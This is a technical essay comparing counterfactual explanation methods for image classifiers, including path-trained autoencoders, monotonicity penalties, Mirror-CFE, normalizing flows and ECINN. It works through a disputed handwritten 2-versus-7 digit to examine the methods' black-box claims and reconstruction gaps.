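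With a fixed decoder, the shortest route between two pictures is usually a curve in latent space, called a geodesic. Many methods don't account for this. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust* (2026) criticises several methods on this point, though it describes the visual counterfactuals they generate as compelling. Ojeda and colleagues account for the curve by changing the decoder so that the straight line gets shorter.

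This introduces a risk that ordinary geodesics don't have. The shortest route between two pictures in pixel space is a pixel blend. A search with a fixed decoder can only use pictures that the decoder already produces, but training that alters the decoder can also shorten the path by making the decoder produce blends. The VAE loss discourages this at the codes of real digits, but no term compares the pictures in the middle of the line with anything real. This cost probably makes more sense alongside the others than on its own, and Ojeda Marin tests some combinations.

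### Does the method need only the classifier's scores?

In the abstract, Ojeda and colleagues stress that they use the classifier as a black box and that "only its evaluation is required". This is true of showing someone a finished row, which takes a decoder and a list of scores, but not of training.

To lower the action, the program has to work out how a small change in each of the decoder's weights would affect the cost. For the minimum hesitant path, and a decoder whose output varies smoothly with its weights $\theta$, the chain rule gives

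$$\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial\theta}=-2\,(f_c-f_a)\,\bigl(\nabla f_c-\nabla f_a\bigr)^{\top}\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}$$

The last factor is how the picture responds to the decoder's weights, which the program can compute because it has the decoder. It can compute the difference $f_c-f_a$ from the classifier's scores, but the scores don't include $\nabla f_c-\nabla f_a$, the slope of that difference with respect to the pixels. The usual way to get this slope is to backpropagate through the classifier, which requires the classifier's weights.

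Ojeda Marin seems to use the usual method, passing the classifier's gradients back to the autoencoder. He evaluates the gradients of the action with the reparametrization trick, which writes a random code as a mean plus scaled noise so that gradients can pass through it. He also compares the classifier to a "fixed discriminator", and in a generative adversarial network the generator learns from the discriminator's gradients. These details don't prove that he uses this method, but he describes no alternative.

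The most direct alternative is to measure the slope by nudging one pixel at a time, which takes 785 evaluations per picture. The simple MNIST setup decodes 2,000 path pictures per round, so each round would need about 1.6 million evaluations. A full run of 25 passes through 60,000 training digits, in batches of 1,024, has about 1,475 rounds, which brings the total to 2.3 billion.

A cheaper method uses the fact that the decoder is random and its probabilities are known. For a given code $z$,

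$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[L_1]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_1(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\bigr]$$

The program draws pictures, scores them, and makes those with low penalties more likely and those with high penalties less likely. This needs only scores, about 3 million for the same run. But the estimates are very noisy, because each picture's penalty is a single number that has to guide changes to 784 pixels. A third option would be to train a copy of the classifier on the classifier's answers and take the slopes from the copy, but then the paths would partly reflect the copy.

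The black-box claim is defensible in principle for the minimum hesitant path, though the training that Ojeda Marin describes appears to use more than evaluations of the classifier. For the minimum transformation path, the claim is wrong as it stands. That path's cost function includes the classifier's slope, so calculating the action requires the slope, and updating the weights requires the slope of the slope. Numerical approximation could avoid this, but would take even more computation. The fixed-length cost function does not use the classifier.

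Part of the disagreement is about what "black box" means. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, which also trains a generator to shift a classifier's output by a chosen amount, calls its classifier a black box but openly assumes access to the classifier's output and gradient. Here the term means a model whose internal workings nobody tries to understand, though the program may still calculate with its weights.

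If the classifier is behind a web service that returns ten scores, the person who wrote the 7 can check any row of pictures against it, but producing the row would take millions of queries or the operator's cooperation. An operator who does the training also chooses the cost function and its weight.

### Does the training hide hesitation?

Suppose the classifier is unsure about a wide range of digits between a 2 and a 7, and gives them all scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A representative row of pictures might be expected to contain several of them, but the minimum hesitant path is trained to contain as few as possible. The decoder can fit all those digits into a very short stretch of the line and use the rest for clear 2s and clear 7s, so the writer would see a classifier that never seems to be in doubt. Ojeda Marin presents the ability to "shape the classifier's behavior along the path" as the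 method's main result, though strictly the training shapes which pictures the classifier is given. He also treats a slowly changing score as a failing of the plain VAE because it doesn't point to any decisive feature, but the classifier's score may really change slowly between the two digits.

The problem can also affect the disputed digit itself. A digit that scores 0.55 for 2 and 0.40 for 7 has a loss of only −0.02. If the decoder redraws it and the pictures next to it as plainer 2s that score 0.95 and 0.03, the loss drops to −0.85. The reconstruction error and the endpoint penalty counteract this, but how well they do so depends on the weights. In a bad case, the row would show a confidently classified 2 in place of a digit that the classifier had scored as nearly a tie.

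Training through the classifier also weakens the decoder's protection against adversarial noise. Training a decoder to make the classifier decisive rewards it for drawing faint patterns that push the scores apart.

The best reply is that the classifier stays fixed, so the number under each picture is its real response to that picture. If it gives one picture 0.04 for 7 and the next 0.96, and the only visible difference is that the lower stroke has moved up, then the classifier does respond to some difference between the two pictures, and the stroke is a plausible cause. A row made to show this contrast works like a pair of dictionary examples, which don't need to include borderline uses. The plain autoencoder also compresses the space between classes, as Theobald and colleagues found, so the width of the doubtful stretch already depended on the generator before anyone added an action to the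 loss.

This reply is adequate for claims about particular pictures, but not for claims about how confident the classifier is between the two digits, how wide the doubtful region is, or how close the disputed digit was to a different label, because the training alters these. Even the claim about the stroke is weaker if the training has combined several changes into the same jump.

Repeating the sampling won't reveal the problem. Ojeda Marin expects training to make the sampled paths more alike, because it pushes them all towards the one path with the lowest action. If ten rows were nearly identical, their agreement would mostly reflect the action. A better check is to print the classifier's scores for the writer's original picture and its reconstruction side by side, and to put a row from an autoencoder trained without the action underneath. If the lower row has a long doubtful stretch and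 the upper row has none, the writer can look at the doubtful pictures that the upper row lacks.

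## How is the score made to change in one direction only?

The minimum hesitant path criterion can give the same value to a row of pictures that switches from 2 to 7 once and a row that switches back and forth. Ojeda and colleagues therefore also require the classifier's decision to change monotonically, meaning in one direction only. If the score for 7 rises at every step, the person who wrote the disputed digit can read each change in the picture as counting towards a 7, at least for this classifier. A fall in the score makes the row harder to interpret. Suppose the lower stroke gets shorter over three pictures while the score goes from 0.40 to 0.60 and back to 0.45. A shorter stroke may help only up to a point, or some less visible change may have outweighed its effect.

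### Counting only the falls

The published constraint is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,B\bigl(l_T\mid x(t)\bigr)<0\qquad\text{for all }t\in[0,T]$$

where $B(l_T\mid x(t))$ is the score that the picture at time $t$ gets for the class of the representative example $x_T$. The sign looks backwards, because the score for the representative's class should rise on the way to the representative. But the interpolation formula that goes with the constraint starts at the representative and ends at the disputed input, so in that direction the score should fall. With time running from the assigned class to the claimed class, the requirement is $df_c/dt>0$.

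Ojeda and colleagues note that this derivative requires a smoothly changing path, which their general notion of a path doesn't, and they approximate it with finite differences:

$$\frac{f_c(x_{j+1})-f_c(x_j)}{t_{j+1}-t_j}$$

This is the change in score between two neighbouring pictures, divided by the time between them. The constraint is still an inequality, though, and training can only lower a number, so the program has to turn the inequality into a cost. Take a row of six pictures with claimed-class scores of 0.05, 0.45, 0.40, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.95:

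| Step | Score before | Score after | Change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.78 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.90 | 0.13 |

Adding up the changes is no use as a penalty. Every score in the middle of the row appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and the total is just the last score minus the first. A row that rose in five equal steps of 0.18 would also total 0.90. The natural reading of the constraint is to count only the falls:

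$$R=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\max\bigl(0,\;f_c(x_j)-f_c(x_{j+1})\bigr)$$

The monotonicity penalty $R$ is 0.13 here. It is zero for any row whose values never fall, and it has its own weight in the total loss.

The formula for $R$ does not divide by time because dividing by short gaps would exaggerate the decoder's randomness, as it does for the velocity in the minimum transformation path. A random drop of 0.01 between pictures 0.001 apart has a slope of −10, while a real drop of 0.08 over a gap of 0.2 has a slope of only −0.4.

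### What the penalty can't promise

A row with scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 has no falls, so its penalty is zero, but the writer learns nothing from the first two steps about what counts towards a 7. Strictly, the constraint requires a rise at every step. The program could enforce that by also penalising any step that rises by less than, say, 0.05. This would conflict with the minimum hesitant path, which favours a single abrupt change.

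The penalty also misses anything that happens between the sampled pictures. If the program had skipped the second and fourth pictures in the table, the remaining scores would be 0.05, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, which rise at every step, so $R$ would be zero for the same path. Leaving out pictures can never increase $R$, and an operator who shows fewer of them will tend to get a row with fewer drops in the score.

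Training also lowers the penalty only on average. Suppose an operator trains one autoencoder on 100 pairs of digits to reuse it for many disputes. If 99 rows have no falls and one has falls totalling 0.50, the average penalty is only 0.005, but the bad row may be the one the writer sees. Ojeda Marin trains separately for each dispute, but even this only lowers an average over many sampled rows, so the writer's row may still contain a fall. Training also has to keep the reconstruction error low, so some falls may remain because removing them would make the digits worse.

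Checking a finished row is much easier than training one. The program can decode several hundred points on the line, submit them to the classifier and look for drops in the score. The check needs only scores from the classifier, so someone other than the operator could run it if they had the decoder and a way to query the classifier.

### Asking a generator for a score

Another option is to make the score an input to the generator. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, a user supplies a picture $x$ and a shift $\delta$, and the generator should return a version of the picture whose score is $f(x)+\delta$. The method handles two classes at a time. If a classifier that only separates 2s from 7s gives the disputed digit a score of 0.23 for 7, then with a shift of 0.5 the generator should return a similar digit that scores 0.73.

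The method divides the range of scores into equal bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and gives the generator the number of the bin that contains the requested score rather than the exact score. An encoder turns the disputed digit into a code, which stays the same for the whole row while the bin number changes. The digit's own bin runs from 0.2 to 0.3. The two bins below it lead towards a plainer 2, and the seven above it lead towards a plainer 7.

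Training has to give the pictures three properties, and each has its own loss. They must look real, they must get the requested score, and the changes must be reversible. For realism, the method uses a conditional generative adversarial network, in which the discriminator $D$ sees the picture together with its bin number $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\bigl[\log D(x,c)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{z,c}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D(G(z,c),c)\bigr)\bigr]$$

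The first term covers real pictures with the bins of their actual scores, and the second covers pictures that the generator $G$ produces from a code $z$ for a requested bin. The discriminator learns to raise their sum, and the generator learns to lower it. The discriminator should treat a perfect 2 generated for the top bin as fake, because no real picture in that bin looks like it.

The discriminator's output has two parts, one for how real the picture looks in general and one for how well it fits the requested bin. Because the bins have an order, the second part is a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each border between bins, so ten bins give nine questions. If the request is for 0.75, a picture that looks like a 0.65 has one wrong answer and a picture that looks like a 0.15 has six, so the penalty is greater for a larger miss.

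Reversibility means that shifting a picture by $\delta$ and then by $-\delta$ should return the original, and that a shift of zero should leave the picture unchanged. This makes the generator less likely to replace the writer's digit with an unrelated 7, because the reverse shift could not then recover the original.

The requested bins go up one at a time, so the score can fall from one picture to the next only if a picture misses its bin. Training reduces such misses but doesn't rule them out, and the same is true of falls in the score under the monotonicity penalty.

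The researchers tested the method on a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities and on one that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Heart size can be measured on an X-ray, which allows a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. The researchers took real X-rays of healthy hearts and generated versions that scored above 0.9 for an enlarged heart, then did the reverse for enlarged hearts, generating versions that scored below 0.1. Heart size differed significantly between the original and generated X-rays, although the training made no explicit use of heart size.

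The paper also compares the generated hearts with real ones from the same class. The p-value was above 0.01 for healthy hearts and below 0.01 for enlarged ones. The paper treats both results as consistent with equal averages, but a p-value below 0.01 normally counts as evidence of a difference. Unless the inequality sign is a misprint, the generator changed the hearts but did not quite match the size of real diseased ones.

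A one-way series can reveal bias in a classifier. In one experiment, researchers trained a smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling person was male, and another on photographs balanced by gender. They generated smiling and unsmiling versions of faces for both classifiers and used a third to label the gender of each result. With the biased classifier, the apparent gender changed in 12% of the faces generated as smiling and 35% of those generated as not smiling. With the balanced classifier, it changed in 7% and 8%, respectively.

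In such a row, the gender changes along with the smile, so a viewer could suspect that the classifier was using gender. The change could also come from the generator, since a generative adversarial network reproduces the biases in its training data, as the paper notes. The comparison is informative about the classifiers only if both generators learned from the same mix of faces, which is worth checking before using a row as evidence of bias.

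Subtracting the picture at one extreme from the picture at the other also gives a map of which pixels matter. When the researchers replaced the pixels that differed most with random values, the classifier's accuracy fell more than it did with randomly chosen maps, so the pixels that the generator changes do matter to the classifier. Accuracy fell about as much with ordinary saliency maps, so the subtraction was no better than these simpler methods at finding important pixels.

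### Reflecting the input across the boundary

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, the encoder is a separate network, and its codes may leave out things that the classifier responds to. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier itself as the encoder. Its method, Mirror-CFE, relies on the simple last layer that most image classifiers have. The earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, $z$, called features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each class. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space, although it is very complicated in pixel space.

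Let $w$ be the weights for 7 minus the weights for 2, and $b$ the difference between the two classes' constants. The margin $m(z)=w^{\top}z+b$ is negative when the classifier prefers 2, positive when it prefers 7 and zero on the boundary. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the disputed digit's features $z_s$ straight towards their reflection:

$$z(k)=z_s-2k\,\frac{m(z_s)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

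At $k=0$ this is the disputed digit, at $k=0.5$ it is on the boundary and at $k=1$ it is the reflection. (The printed formula divides by the length of $w$ once instead of twice, which puts $k=0.5$ on the boundary only if that length is 1.)

Substituting the formula into the margin gives $m(z(k))=(1-2k)\,m(z_s)$. With only two classes, the score for 7 is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a digit that starts at 0.05 has these intended scores:

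| $k$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 7 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The algebra makes the intended class's score rise along the whole line, so no penalty is needed. With more than two classes, Mirror-CFE searches for a point where the scores for 2 and 7 have swapped and the last layer's sums for the other classes are unchanged. If it finds that point exactly, the score for 7 still rises along the whole line.

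When a decision is close, swapping the two scores produces another close decision. A digit that scores 0.55 for 2 and 0.40 for 7 has a reflection that scores 0.40 for 2 and 0.55 for 7, so its row never reaches a clear 7. That may be enough for a writer who only wants to know what would have tipped the decision, but not for one who wants to see what the classifier considers a clear 7.

The guarantee does not extend to the pictures generated from the features. Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to draw an image for every point on the line. One loss penalises the difference between the scores intended at a point and the scores the classifier gives the finished picture. Another does the same for the features, and there are also losses for realism and for rebuilding real pictures. On average, the classifier's score for a picture differed from the intended one by 0.014 on MNIST, 0.024 on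 small pictures of clothes and 0.015 on pictures of blood cells.

Errors that small should rarely reverse the order of ten pictures whose scores are 0.1 apart. In an animation of 100 frames, the score changes by only about 0.01 per frame, so the errors are as large as the steps. Neighbouring frames probably have similar errors, which would help keep the scores in order, but only checking each row can confirm that.

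Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a rising score doesn't ensure visible changes. When they used an ordinary loss for keeping the new picture close to the original, the generator learned to add imperceptible noise that changed the label, which made the results adversarial examples. They replaced that loss with one based on ratios:

$$\frac{|x_k-x_t|}{|x_s-x_k|}\approx\frac{\lVert z_k-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_s-z_k\rVert}$$

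Here $x_s$ is the disputed picture, $x_k$ is the generated one and $x_t$ is a real picture from the target class, in this case a 7. If the features of $x_k$ are twice as far from those of $x_s$ as from those of $x_t$, the same should be roughly true of its pixels. Most of the experiments use a 20% tolerance.

This loss only partly solved the problem. On the digits, the first picture past the boundary had small, sensible edits, such as part of a line rubbed out. On the clothes, the first pictures past the boundary were still adversarial examples, except where a T-shirt turned into a pullover by growing sleeves. The blood cell example was also adversarial. In these adversarial cases, visible changes came later, as the score rose further.

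Blurring should destroy imperceptible noise, but on all three datasets, 99% of the first pictures past the boundary kept their new label after blurring. A blur test therefore can't replace looking at the pictures. If the score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 while the picture looks the same, the writer learns nothing from those steps.

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran Mirror-CFE on the kind of error in dispute here. In one example, the classifier had read a 4 as a 9, and they generated a path from 9 back to 4. When $k$ was near 0.8, the top of the digit bent upwards and the score for 4 rose sharply. The formula puts the steepest rise at 0.5, so the picture seems to have lagged behind the intended score here. In another example, the classifier had read a checked coat as a shirt. The path removed the checks, which is consistent with many shirts in that collection having them.

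The method needs the classifier's internal features and a particular kind of layer near the end of the network, so a writer who can only send pictures to a web service could not use it.

### Moving one coordinate and keeping the rest

*Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) presents a method that needs much less access. The method is designed for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Its decoder takes the model's prediction and a code for everything else about the picture. In the paper's MNIST experiment, the model predicts a digit's rotation, from 0 to 45 degrees. The code should describe the handwriting and stroke thickness but not the angle.

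To keep the angle out of the code, they train a second model to predict the angle from the code, and train the encoder to make that model fail. If it succeeds, the decoder can only get the angle from the other input. A path then keeps the code fixed and changes the requested prediction in a straight line:

$$\hat y(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\hat y_q+\alpha\,\hat y_t$$

where $\hat y_q$ is the prediction for the original picture, $\hat y_t$ is the target and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. For a digit at 10 degrees and a target of 45, the halfway request is 27.5 degrees. Unlike an ordinary latent path, this one can't also drift towards thicker strokes, provided the separation worked.

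The requested predictions are chosen to rise, but the model's actual predictions for the generated pictures may not follow them. The published algorithm therefore runs the model on each picture and accepts it only if the prediction is within a set tolerance of the request. If the requests are 0.10 apart and every accepted picture is within 0.05 of its request, no two accepted pictures can be out of order. Failed requests leave gaps in the row. In the experiments, Zhao and colleagues requested predictions 0.2 higher on a normalised scale, and about 90% of the attempts succeeded on rotated digits, used-car prices and house prices.

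The same design could work for a disputed label, with the classifier's score for 7 in place of the angle. It would also need far fewer queries than training with an action does when only scores are available. Its training uses the classifier's predictions as labels and never uses its slope, so it needs only one query per training picture, or 60,000 for MNIST. Generating a row takes a few more queries.

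Scores are harder to work with than angles, though. Zhao and colleagues could rotate digits to every angle between 0 and 45 degrees, but a good digit classifier gives most real digits a score near 0 or 1. The decoder would have only a few unusual digits, or none, from which to learn what a digit with a score of 0.5 looks like. The middle bins in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* have the same weakness, which matters because the label changes in the middle of the row.

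### When the classifier's score really does fall

Suppose a classifier trained on few 7s with crossbars gives those 7s lower scores. The representative 7 at the end of the row has a crossbar. On an unconstrained path, straightening the lower stroke of the writer's digit raises the score for 7 from 0.40 to 0.75. The crossbar then appears, and the score drops to 0.55. Finally, the top stroke gets longer, and the score rises to 0.95.

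The monotonicity penalty for that drop is 0.20. Training can remove the penalty by making the crossbar appear while the top stroke is getting longer, so that the rise from the longer stroke hides the drop from the crossbar. The scores might then be 0.40, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. A writer who reads each step as evidence for a 7 would conclude that the crossbar raised the score, when it actually lowered it. If the disputed digit also has a crossbar, the constrained row has hidden a likely cause of the wrong label.

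The problem is worse when the score is an input to the generator. The curve of scores under such a row rises evenly because the generator was given evenly rising scores, so its shape mostly shows how closely the generator's output matches the scores requested. The pictures can still be informative. Mirror-CFE's animations also plot how much the pixels have changed at each step, and a large visible change for a small gain in score is more informative about the classifier than the score curve is.

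There is still a reasonable case for the constraint. Many latent paths connect two digits, and the score may fall along one of them because of the decoder. A straight line might pass through a smudge or something like a 3, where the score for 7 would drop for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Removing that kind of drop makes the row a better explanation. However, the row shows only that the classifier's score can rise steadily between the two digits, not that it usually does, and the penalty is the same whether a smudge or a crossbar causes the drop.

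To tell them apart, the writer can use the unconstrained row from the autoencoder trained without the action, provided it was also trained without the monotonicity penalty. Both this row and the constrained row need enough points to catch short dips, and the writer should report the requested and delivered scores together for any row built from requested scores. If the unconstrained score falls, the writer can look at the picture at the bottom of the dip. A smudge suggests a fault in the decoder, but if the picture is a clean 7 with a low score for 7, the writer can cite it as an example the classifier gets wrong.

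## How is the path tied to the real inputs at its ends?

The row of pictures that explains the writer's digit contains the decoder's reconstruction instead of the digit itself, and the classifier may score the two differently. Suppose the writer's 7 scores 0.93 for 2, mainly because it ends in a long curled foot. The decoder draws the foot shorter, so the reconstruction scores only 0.61. The row then starts at 0.61 and crosses the decision boundary after a small change to the top stroke.

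Every score in that row is real, but the row explains a decision the classifier didn't make. The writer would conclude that the label was a close call and that the top stroke decided it. If the classifier only separates 2s from 7s, the boundary is at 0.5, so the score had to fall by 0.43 to reach it. The row doesn't show 0.32 of that fall, which happened between the writer's picture and the first picture in the row. In the full series, which starts at a plain 2, the same gap is in the middle, where the two lines meet.

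### Why disputed inputs suffer most

An autoencoder that minimises squared error does best when it decodes each code to the average of all the pictures that share it. *Analyzing multimodal probability measures with autoencoders* (2023) interprets autoencoders in this way, as conditional expectations. If 20 training digits have almost the same code and only one has a crossbar, each pixel of the crossbar is white (1) in that digit and black (0) in the other 19. The average is 0.05, so the crossbar is almost invisible in the output. A typical digit loses little from this averaging, but disputed digits are more likely to be unusual, and the unusual feature that is lost may be the one people disagree about.

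Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, show the effect on photographs of faces. Their rebuilt pictures differed slightly from the originals, most visibly when the composition was unusual or the background was busy. In one case, an arm didn't come through properly. (The generator there was a generative adversarial network, which has no encoder of its own, so a separate procedure had to find the code.)

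The same pull towards typical inputs can be useful elsewhere. Kyatham, Mishra and Prathosh (2020), in *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience*, use an autoencoder to map adversarial examples back to ordinary data before a classifier sees them. This helps only if the classifier labels the reconstruction differently from the input. In a dispute, that change of label is a problem. If faint specks from a scanner caused the wrong label, the reconstruction may lose the specks and the classifier may label it a 7. A row meant to explain the wrong label would then start with an image that the classifier labels correctly.

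### The endpoint penalty

In their theory, Ojeda and colleagues say that the sampled paths start and end exactly at the real pictures "under appropriate reconstruction assumptions". Those assumptions can't hold exactly in an ordinary VAE, which encodes each picture as a Gaussian cloud. Each cloud gives some probability to every region of latent space, so the clouds of any two pictures overlap, and a code in the overlap would have to decode with certainty to both pictures.

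Training can still bring the ends close, and the final loss in the slides has a term that seems to be for this:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[S[x]\bigr]+\lambda_m r_m+\lambda_e r_e$$

The subscript $m$ presumably means "monotonic", and $e$ presumably means "end" or "edge", since one of the comparison models is called VAE-EDGE. The slides give a formula for only one of the two extra terms, the monotonicity constraint, and it is labeled $r_e$, probably by mistake.

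The endpoint term therefore has to be guessed. Two forms seem natural, though neither comes from Ojeda and colleagues. One matches the pixels and the other matches the classifier's scores:

$$E_{\text{pixel}}=\lVert \tilde x(0)-x_0\rVert^2+\lVert \tilde x(1)-x_T\rVert^2$$

$$E_{\text{score}}=\sum_k\bigl[f_k(\tilde x(0))-f_k(x_0)\bigr]^2+\sum_k\bigl[f_k(\tilde x(1))-f_k(x_T)\bigr]^2$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_T$ are the real pictures at the ends of the path, $\tilde x(0)$ and $\tilde x(1)$ are their decoded versions, and $k$ runs over the classes. With two classes, the digit whose score drops from 0.93 to 0.61 adds 0.32² for each class to the score form, or about 0.20 in total.

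The VAE loss already penalises pixel errors for every training picture, so the pixel form mostly gives extra weight to the few pictures in the dispute. It is a poor guide to what matters, though:

| Change to the picture | Squared pixel error |
|---|---|
| Noise of the average size that made Szegedy and colleagues' small classifier fail | about 2.6 |
| Erasing a crossbar of eight white pixels | 8 |
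| Moving a vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, one pixel sideways | 40 |

The last change has the largest error, even though it is almost invisible and probably harmless. The first change can flip the label. A decoder is unlikely to produce such noise by accident, but training it through the classifier can cause it to do so.

The score form has the opposite weakness, because any picture with the right scores satisfies it, including a 2 written by someone else that happens to score 0.93. The decoder could also leave the foot short and add a faint pattern that pushes the score back up. Like the action, this form requires the classifier's slope during training. Charachon, Ardon and colleagues (2020) use a requirement of this kind in *Combining Similarity and Adversarial Learning to Generate Visual Explanation*. They train one generator to make a "similar" image that the classifier treats like the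 input and another to make an image that it treats differently, then derive the explanation from the two images.

Using both forms together closes the easiest loopholes, but it doesn't determine what happens just after the start of the row. The decoder can learn to draw the writer's digit at exactly the right code while its output for neighbouring codes stays the same, so the row might begin with a score of 0.93 and continue with 0.61. The gap remains, but it is now between the first two pictures, where the writer can see it. If the foot shrinks between them and the score drops by 0.32, the writer has learned something important.

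### The 2-versus-7 figure

Ojeda and colleagues plot the score for 2 against position along the path for the 2 that should have been a 7. They do this for three models, VAE, VAE-EDGE and PATH-VAE, with a row of pictures for each. Judging by the names, the first is the plain autoencoder, the second adds the endpoint penalty, and the third adds the action, though it isn't clear whether PATH-VAE also keeps the penalty.

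If that reading is right, the comparison is sensible because it separates the effect of the ends from the effect of the action. But it covers only one pair of classes, the vertical axis is marked only at 0 and 1, and there is no table of endpoint errors. To judge the penalty, a reader would need the classifier's scores for the real pictures next to the two ends of each curve. The plot also shows only the score for 2, so when that score falls, a reader can't tell whether the score for 7, 3 or another of the ten classes is rising.

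### Why exact ends cost smoothness

The overlap that trains the decoder between two codes also mixes the pictures at the ends. In the earlier example with single-number codes, the 2 and the 7 had overlapping clouds centred on −0.5 and 0.5, with a spread of 0.6. A code of 0.5 is the centre of the 7's cloud, but it also comes from the 2's cloud some of the time. If the two pictures are equally common, the chance that it came from the 7 is

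$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5/0.36}}\approx 0.80$$

The decoder's best picture at the 7's own code is therefore a blend of 80% of the 7 and 20% of the 2. Real autoencoders use codes with more than one number, so they usually mix similar digits, but the mixing happens for the same reason. A heavy endpoint penalty pushes the clouds at the ends to shrink or move away from their neighbours, so the decoder gets less training on the stretch next to each end.

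Later autoencoder methods haven't necessarily solved this. LAPACE, for example, also starts its paths from a reconstruction.

### Generators that run exactly in reverse

A *normalizing flow* is a generator made entirely of steps that a program can undo. In a common design, each step leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. Suppose a step receives the pair (2, 3). From the 2, a network computes a scale of 2 and a shift of 1, so the 3 becomes 7 and the output is (2, 7). To undo the step, the program reads the 2, computes the same scale and shift, and recovers the 3 from (7 − 1)/2. The network can be as complicated as the designer likes, because the program never has to invert it.

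Every picture then has exactly one code, and decoding that code returns the picture, apart from rounding error, so training needs no penalty for poor reconstruction. The code for an MNIST digit has 784 numbers, as many as the digit has pixels. Training adjusts the steps until the codes of real pictures look like draws from a Gaussian.

Dombrowski and colleagues use such a flow for what they call diffeomorphic counterfactuals. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.) They find the code of the disputed input and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the claimed-class score:

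$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f_c\bigl(g(z)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is the flow and $\eta$ is the step size. In their experiments on classifiers, they stop when the score passes 0.99.

Since a flow can draw any picture, including one with adversarial noise, it isn't obvious why this works better than changing the pixels directly. The reason is in how a step of the code changes the picture. For small steps, the change is

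$$\eta\,JJ^{\top}\nabla_x f_c$$

where $J$ is again the table of how strongly each pixel responds to each number in the code. Suppose that moving the code by one unit changes the picture by 1 unit in a direction in which real digits vary, and by 0.01 units in a direction that is only noise. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ multiplies the slope by 1 in the first direction and by 0.0001 in the second. Even if the classifier's score is 100 times as steep in the noise direction, the noise makes up only about 1% of the step. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained flow, the factor for the noise directions goes to zero as the real data get closer to a thin surface.

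They checked this on artificial points along a three-dimensional helix, where they could measure the distance exactly. One class was on the upper half and the other on the lower. In 1,000 successful runs, ordinary search in the input space ended a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, while search through the flow's codes ended at 0.01. On MNIST, they turned 4s into 9s. The gap at the top of the 4 closed into a loop, while the stroke width and slant stayed the same. An independently trained, simpler classifier agreed with the new label much more often than it did for adversarial examples.

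The method works with a classifier that someone else has already trained, and the same flow can serve many classifiers. The method needs the classifier's slope, so a web service that returns only ten scores isn't enough. It also uses a lot of memory, because each layer has to hold as many numbers as the picture, which is about 3.1 million for a colour photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. For pictures this large, Dombrowski and colleagues switched to a generative adversarial network and gave up the exact code. The difference maps for these approximate versions compare the counterfactual with the *rebuilt* original, so they don't show anything lost in rebuilding.

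Only the start of this path matches a real picture. The path ends where the score passes 0.99, and the image there needn't resemble any particular 7. An operator could instead use the flow to draw a line between the disputed digit and a representative 7, so that both ends match real pictures exactly. But with codes of 784 numbers, the code halfway along a straight line between two codes at right angles is more than 11 standard deviations shorter than a typical code, so an arc or a rescaled line would be safer.

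Counterfactual methods still use flows, sometimes for purposes other than recovering a latent code. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses one to check whether a proposed counterfactual lies where data are dense.

### When the classifier itself runs in reverse

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, go further and make the classifier invertible. The network $h$ turns a picture into a code, and the label is the class whose mean code is nearest. To explain why a digit is a 2 and not a 7, ECINN averages the codes of all training digits that the classifier labels 2, does the same for 7, and moves the disputed digit's code along the difference $\Delta$ between the averages:

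$$\hat x=h^{-1}\bigl(h(x)+\alpha\Delta\bigr)$$

There is no search. One pass through the network gives the code, and one pass back gives the new picture.

Hvilshøj and colleagues show two counterfactual pictures for each input. The "tipping-point" one is on the boundary, where both classes are equally likely, and the "convincing" one is well past it. They compute the tipping-point value $\alpha_0$ exactly and set the convincing value to $\alpha_1=\alpha_0+\tfrac45(1-\alpha_0)$. For example, if codes were single numbers, with a mean of 0 for images of 2s and 10 for images of 7s, an image with code 3 would need $\alpha_0=0.2$ to reach the boundary at 5. Its convincing counterfactual would have $\alpha_1=0.84$ and a code of 11.4.

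Increasing $\alpha$ gradually from 0 would give a path along which the log of the ratio between the scores for 7 and 2 changes at a constant rate, a property that the earlier methods lack. The inverse is exact, so feeding a finished picture back into the classifier returns the code it came from. The real scores therefore match the intended ones all along the path, whereas Mirror-CFE's generator only approximates them. Rounding the pixels for display or cutting off values outside the grey scale can still introduce small differences.

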